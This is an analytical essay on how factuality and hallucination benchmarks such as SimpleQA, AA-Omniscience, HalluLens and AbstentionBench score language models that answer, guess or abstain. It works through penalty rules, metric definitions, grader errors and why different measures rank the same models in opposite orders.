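Open rubrics are useful only if models respond to them. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong on more than 10% of questions. At a penalty of 100, answering beats abstaining only when the answer is more than about 99% likely to be right. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong scores about −9 per question.

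Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged.

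Abstention rates above 90% leave little room for an increase, but the higher threshold also added at most 3.4 points in four other models, whose abstention rates with the line were between 38% and 66%. Moon also told the 12 versions how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

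*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, so every answer was wrong, and stated a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for wrong answers. According to Moon, the instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did.

The four models in the *Nature* experiment responded better, and they were much larger than Moon's. Kalai and colleagues can also reply that a test is supposed to reveal such failures. They propose testing each model at several penalties, and a model that ignores the stated rule will score badly at some of them. A single penalty can't show whether a model follows the rule, because a model that abstains more when given a rule may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than to the threshold.

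### Users who state no threshold

People who ask a chatbot for a birthday rarely tell it to answer only if it is 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A closed test could set a different penalty for each question, based on how much harm an error would do, and so measure whether a model can judge the stakes without being told them. They consider this possible but difficult, because someone would have to quantify each harm.

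The choice of penalty can also change which model ranks first. With open rubrics and without the consistency check, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 0.50 to 0.49 when errors carried no penalty, but lost by 0.18 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues reply that how bad an error is depends on the context and is partly subjective, so no single penalty could be right everywhere. Stating the penalty in the question makes the test fair to the models, because the scoring rule is then part of their input. But people choosing a model for a hospital would still need to look at scores for a different penalty than people choosing one for a quiz app.

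### Knowing when to abstain

Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can estimate its own chance of being right. If a model gets 60% of questions right but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, then at a penalty of 3 it scores best by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues reply that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers, and takes much less computation. A small model with no ability in Māori can abstain from a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The second case is harder and more typical of the questions on which models hallucinate.

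Moon's results suggest that models have some knowledge of whether their answers are correct but fail to use it. Moon asked the 12 model versions whether their own answers were correct, used questions with known answers to convert their replies into probabilities, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this system answered 46% of questions and was right on 71% of those. With the "I abstain" line, the same models answered only 7% and were right on 82% of those. The system with the external threshold scored higher for all 12 versions. However, when Moon fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

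### Incentives and lower bounds

Even when guessing provably scores higher, a model can avoid errors by abstaining whenever it is unsure and accepting a slightly lower score. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound for calibrated models is a separate result that holds under any scoring rule. It doesn't apply to the memorizer, because the memorizer abstains more often than abstentions appear in its training data. If errors carry no penalty, the memorizer scores lower than a model that also guesses, but with a penalty of 1, it scores higher on birthdays. The scoring rule therefore affects whether developers have a reason to build models to which the bound doesn't apply.

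The proof cannot settle the empirical question of whether test scores are the main reason that deployed models still guess. The training studies show that rewarding only correct answers can eliminate abstention, and the *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a method that reduces errors. Neither measures how much such scores influence which models developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its ordinary accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's, so accuracy on that test cannot have been decisive.

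## What current factuality benchmarks count as failure

On a current benchmark of 3,000 factual questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gives false answers to about 17%, but its published hallucination rate is 50%. The hallucination rate is higher because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly. Comparing a benchmark result with a theorem, or with another benchmark, therefore requires knowing which responses count as failures and which questions the rate is calculated over.

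### Ten popular evaluations

For their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular evaluations treat "I don't know". Nine of them use binary grading and give it no credit:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions)
- MATH and Omni-MATH (mathematics)
- BBH and MuSR (reasoning)
- IFEval (following instructions)
- SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software)

WildBench, the tenth benchmark, uses a language model to rate answers to users' requests from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues concluded from its rubric that even here an abstention may score lower than a passable answer that contains false statements.

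The old tests have changed less than the set of tests people look at. Humanity's Last Exam has a cleaned-up successor, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Its prompt asks for a confidence score with every answer, but the result is still the share of questions a model gets right at the first attempt, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis, which runs AA-Omniscience, combines several tests into an overall ranking called the Intelligence Index. GPQA and MMLU-Pro counted towards the index in 2025 but no longer do. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of it, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. The published rules for the other eight tests in the index list no points for declining a question.

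Some newer tests of longer tasks do penalize harmful or false output, but only by reducing the score to zero. In AutomationBench-AA, a model operates simulated business software and scores zero on a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. A model that submits no work also scores zero, so it loses no points by attempting a task, even when failure is likely.

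### SimpleQA and the F-score

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and not attempted if it neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. For the question about the schoolteacher's birthday, "Probably 30 September" therefore counts as incorrect and "in autumn" as not attempted.

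With $C$ correct answers and $I$ incorrect ones among $N$ questions, the benchmark has three measures:

$$\text{overall correct} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{correct given attempted} = \frac{C}{C+I}, \qquad F = \frac{2C}{N+C+I}.$$

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the other two measures. Of 1,000 questions, the model in the earlier example answers 500 precisely and correctly, 100 vaguely and 100 falsely, and abstains on 300. It gets 50% of all questions right and 83.3% of the 600 it attempted, excluding vague answers, so its F-score is 62.5%.

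The F-score penalizes wrong answers only mildly. One more attempt with probability $p$ of being right adds an average of $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score when $p > F/2$. The model in the example should therefore guess whenever its chance of being right is above about 31%. Since $F$ is at most 1, this threshold never exceeds 50%, and it is lowest for the lowest-scoring models. Even so, the F-score reverses the accuracy ranking of the two OpenAI models from 2025 whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but its F-score is 24%, against 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half the questions.

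*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps the F-score but reduces the question set to 1,000 prompts, because some of the original reference answers were wrong and some topics were overrepresented. It also gives the grading model better instructions.

### Two measures in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for partial answers. Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses. Jackson and colleagues define

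$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The model in the example has an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 20%. Since October 2026, when version 1.1 of the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis has called the index a "net score". In its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, Anthropic uses the same term for the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

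The net score is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1, so it favours answering whenever confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate never favours answering, and even a correct answer can raise it. Suppose the model in the example learns 100 new facts and correctly answers 100 questions on which it used to abstain. It still gives 100 false answers, but the number of responses that are not fully correct falls from 500 to 400, so its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 25%.

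One advantage of this denominator is that easy questions do not affect the rate. Removing 200 of the questions that the model in the example gets right would lower its accuracy from 50% to 37.5% and raise the share of its attempts that are false from 14.3% to 20%, but the hallucination rate would stay at 20%. Version 1.1 did drop questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the lower net scores of most models to the new question set, not to any decline in the models.

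### Refusals and claims

HalluLens (Bang et al., 2025) defines hallucination as a conflict with a model's training data or its input, and distinguishes this from factual accuracy. One of its tasks consists of short questions based on Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data. For this task, HalluLens reports how often a model refuses to answer and how often it hallucinates when it does answer. The second figure is a selective risk, and the first is the share of questions it excludes.

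*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations rather than on single answers. It starts from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and continues each one over several turns, so an early mistake can affect later answers. The judge checks each claim and counts it as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and more than 30% with it. As with other per-claim scores, a model can do well by saying little.

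For the 1,000 questions, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, overall correct | correct answers, out of all questions | 50% |
| SimpleQA, correct given attempted | correct answers, out of correct and false ones | 83.3% |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, F-score | harmonic mean of the two above | 62.5% |
| AA-Omniscience and Anthropic, net score | correct minus false answers, out of all questions | 40 |
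| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | false answers, out of all responses not fully correct | 20% |
| HalluLens, refusals | abstentions, out of all questions | 30% |
| HalluLens, hallucination rate | false answers, out of all answers given | 14.3% |

The last figure assumes that the judge accepts the vague answers. If it rejects them, the figure is 28.6%. Counting claims, as HalluHard does, would also give 14.3% if every answer contained one claim and the claims in the vague answers were supported.

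### Models in opposite orders

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it answered 58% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, 10 percentage points more than Google's older Gemini 4 Argon, but it also had a higher hallucination rate, at 11% compared with Argon's 4%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on the net score, with 67. Because the net score is accuracy minus the share of false answers, one can work out the figures that Artificial Analysis does not quote. Those marked "about" in the first three columns below come from this calculation, as do the last two columns:

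| Model (reasoning setting) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | False answers per 1,000 questions | False share of correct and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 120 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 170 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 46 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 48% | 4% | 46 | 21 | 4% |

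Accuracy and hallucination rate rank these four models in exactly opposite orders. The net score gives a third order, and the last column gives a fourth. The last column should matter most to someone who has just received a definite answer, and Fable 5.2 does better there than Opus 5.5 despite its higher hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 looks bad on hallucination rate mainly because few of its responses are not correct, and it seldom abstains on those.

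If Carbon had given the same number of false answers as Argon, its rate would have been 5%, compared with Argon's 4%. The rest of the increase comes from Carbon's additional false answers. Per 1,000 questions, Carbon gives about 25 more false answers than Argon and about 100 more correct ones. Carbon therefore scores higher unless the penalty for a false answer is at least about four times the credit for a correct one.

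The first version of the benchmark had similar reversals. When it came out in late 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, came first on the index. Jackson and colleagues placed Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with less knowledge and more reliability because its hallucination rate was only 26%. It was reliable in the sense that when it didn't give a correct answer, it usually declined to answer. But its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 false answers for every 16 correct ones. This means 58% of its definite answers were wrong, slightly more than GPT-5's 56%.

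Very small models can do well on this measure too. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with around a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. By the formula, 99% of its responses that were not correct were abstentions or partial answers.

The Intelligence Index inherits the problem. Out of a possible 15 points for AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 for accuracy and about 2.14 for its hallucination rate, for a total of 10.04. If it turned ten abstentions per 1,000 questions into correct answers, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 60%, and its total would fall to 10.00. A model loses points for this kind of improvement whenever its hallucination rate is more than twice the share of its responses that are not correct, which is possible only for a very accurate model.

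### What 4.2% is a percentage of

Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. Carbon's reasoning setting determines how much computation the model uses before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists a rounded rate of 4% at the medium setting and 11% at the high setting, which took first place on the index.

The 4.2% is a share of the responses that were not fully correct, and neither figure is a share of all questions. Voss adds that 4.2% is the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so at most 55% of Carbon's responses were not fully correct. False answers therefore make up at most 2.3% of all questions and at most about 5% of the definite answers. Reading the 4.2% as a share of all questions makes Carbon look worse than it is. A model that is wrong whenever it isn't right has a hallucination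 rate of 100% whatever its accuracy, and the same misreading would imply that it answered every question wrongly.

Reporting the rate to a decimal place is also too precise. With 3,000 questions, the 4.2% corresponds to at most 69 false answers among 1,650 responses. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the sampling error alone is about one percentage point in either direction. A model also answers each question only once, which adds to the uncertainty.

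Voss compares the figure with results from the company Vectara's leaderboard, including 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models in that test summarize a document they are given. Because they have the facts in front of them, the comparison doesn't show that the older Flash model hallucinates less than Carbon. Jackson and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a model with both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

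### Faults in the grading

All these benchmarks use language models as graders, and two kinds of response are particularly hard for them to grade. The first is a correct answer in an unexpected form. If the reference gives the schoolteacher's married name and the model gives her maiden name, a grader without information linking the two names will mark the correct answer wrong. The second is an abstention that includes a possible answer, such as "I can't confirm the date, but one source gives 30 September". A person might call this declining to answer, and a grader may do the same because of the opening words, but the rules of both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience make it incorrect because it names a date.

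Mistakes like these matter most for the models with the best scores. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. If a model answers 45% of 3,000 questions correctly, the grader will mark 27 of those correct answers as false. If the model's published hallucination rate is 4.2%, those 27 are more than a third of the 69 answers counted as false. Mistaking 1% of the model's abstentions for false answers could add another 16. A 2% error rate would be good for an automatic grader. The one Lee and colleagues used for conformal abstention disagreed with human annotators on about 8% of answers.

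Jackson and colleagues tried four graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human grading. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis switched to GPT-5.6 Luna and corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Wrong reference answers can also distort scores. When OpenAI released SimpleQA, it estimated that about 3% of the questions had a problem of this kind. If 3% of the reference answers in a set were false, a model that gave the true answer to every question would have an accuracy of 97%. All its other responses would contradict the reference, so its hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience formula would be 100%. If it abstained on exactly those questions, its hallucination rate would be zero. A model that had memorized the reference answers, including the false ones, would get a perfect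 score.

### Questions without an answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience is supposed to have a single correct answer, so abstaining is at best a harmless failure to give it. Declining is the right response to other questions, such as those that ask for the birthday of a schoolteacher who never existed or the name of a woman's brother when she had three.

HalluLens includes a task of the first kind, which asks about invented things, such as a made-up animal or medicine, and measures how often a model describes them as if they were real. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, combines 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as ones that have no known answer, leave out necessary information, or rest on a false premise. It measures *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and *precision*, the share of the model's abstentions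 that were on unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

Suppose someone adds 100 unanswerable questions to the 1,000, and the model abstains on 60 of them and invents answers to the other 40. Its abstention recall is 60%, but its precision is 17% (60 out of 360), because its 300 earlier abstentions were on questions that have answers. Whether a model should abstain depends on the question in AbstentionBench and on the model's knowledge in AA-Omniscience. If a model doesn't know the schoolteacher's birthday, "I don't know" is its best response in AA-Omniscience, but AbstentionBench counts it as a needless abstention, since somebody knows the date and the question is clear.

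Adding unanswerable questions to an ordinary benchmark without changing its formulas produces odd results. If the 60 right abstentions count as "not attempted", the model gets no credit for them, and even a perfect model can reach a net score of only 91. If they count as correct, the original model's net score rises from 33 to 38, as it should. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 23.3% to 25.9%, because the rate's denominator excludes correct responses and so no longer includes these abstentions.

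### What a good score establishes

A benchmark result is a frequency measured on one set of questions, with one prompt and one grader. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues told models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. They also tested the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. People who ask a chatbot for a birthday give no such instruction, and nobody selects their questions for difficulty. The rate of false answers in ordinary use could be higher or lower than in the test.

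Within these limits, a score can put a bound on a model's error rate. If a model answered 3,000 questions randomly sampled from a larger pool without a single error, one could be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 0.1% of that pool. There is little sign in AA-Omniscience that public questions are a worse guide than private ones, even though models may have seen the public answers in training. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of 0.2 points between net scores on the two kinds of question, with lower scores on the public ones.

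Even a perfect score would not refute the theorem of Xu and colleagues or the limits that Imamura describes, because a lookup table could hold all 3,000 answers. A bad score would not confirm them either. Opus 4.5 made many false claims in HalluHard even when it could search the web. Xu and colleagues exclude that case from their result, so those errors must have another explanation.

The lower bound of Kalai and colleagues is about frequencies, so it is closer to what a benchmark measures. But testing it requires the singleton rate of the relevant facts in the training data and the miscalibration term $\delta$, and benchmark results include neither. Carbon and Argon may give few false answers because abstentions are more frequent in their output than in their training data, which the bound allows.

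The 4.2% is a measured rate that could be lowered, though Voss calls it "a meaningful error floor" and describes hallucination as built into how language models work. Carbon's rate changes from 11% to 4% with its reasoning setting, and a developer could lower it further by withholding the answers in which the model has least confidence, though this would also withhold some correct ones.
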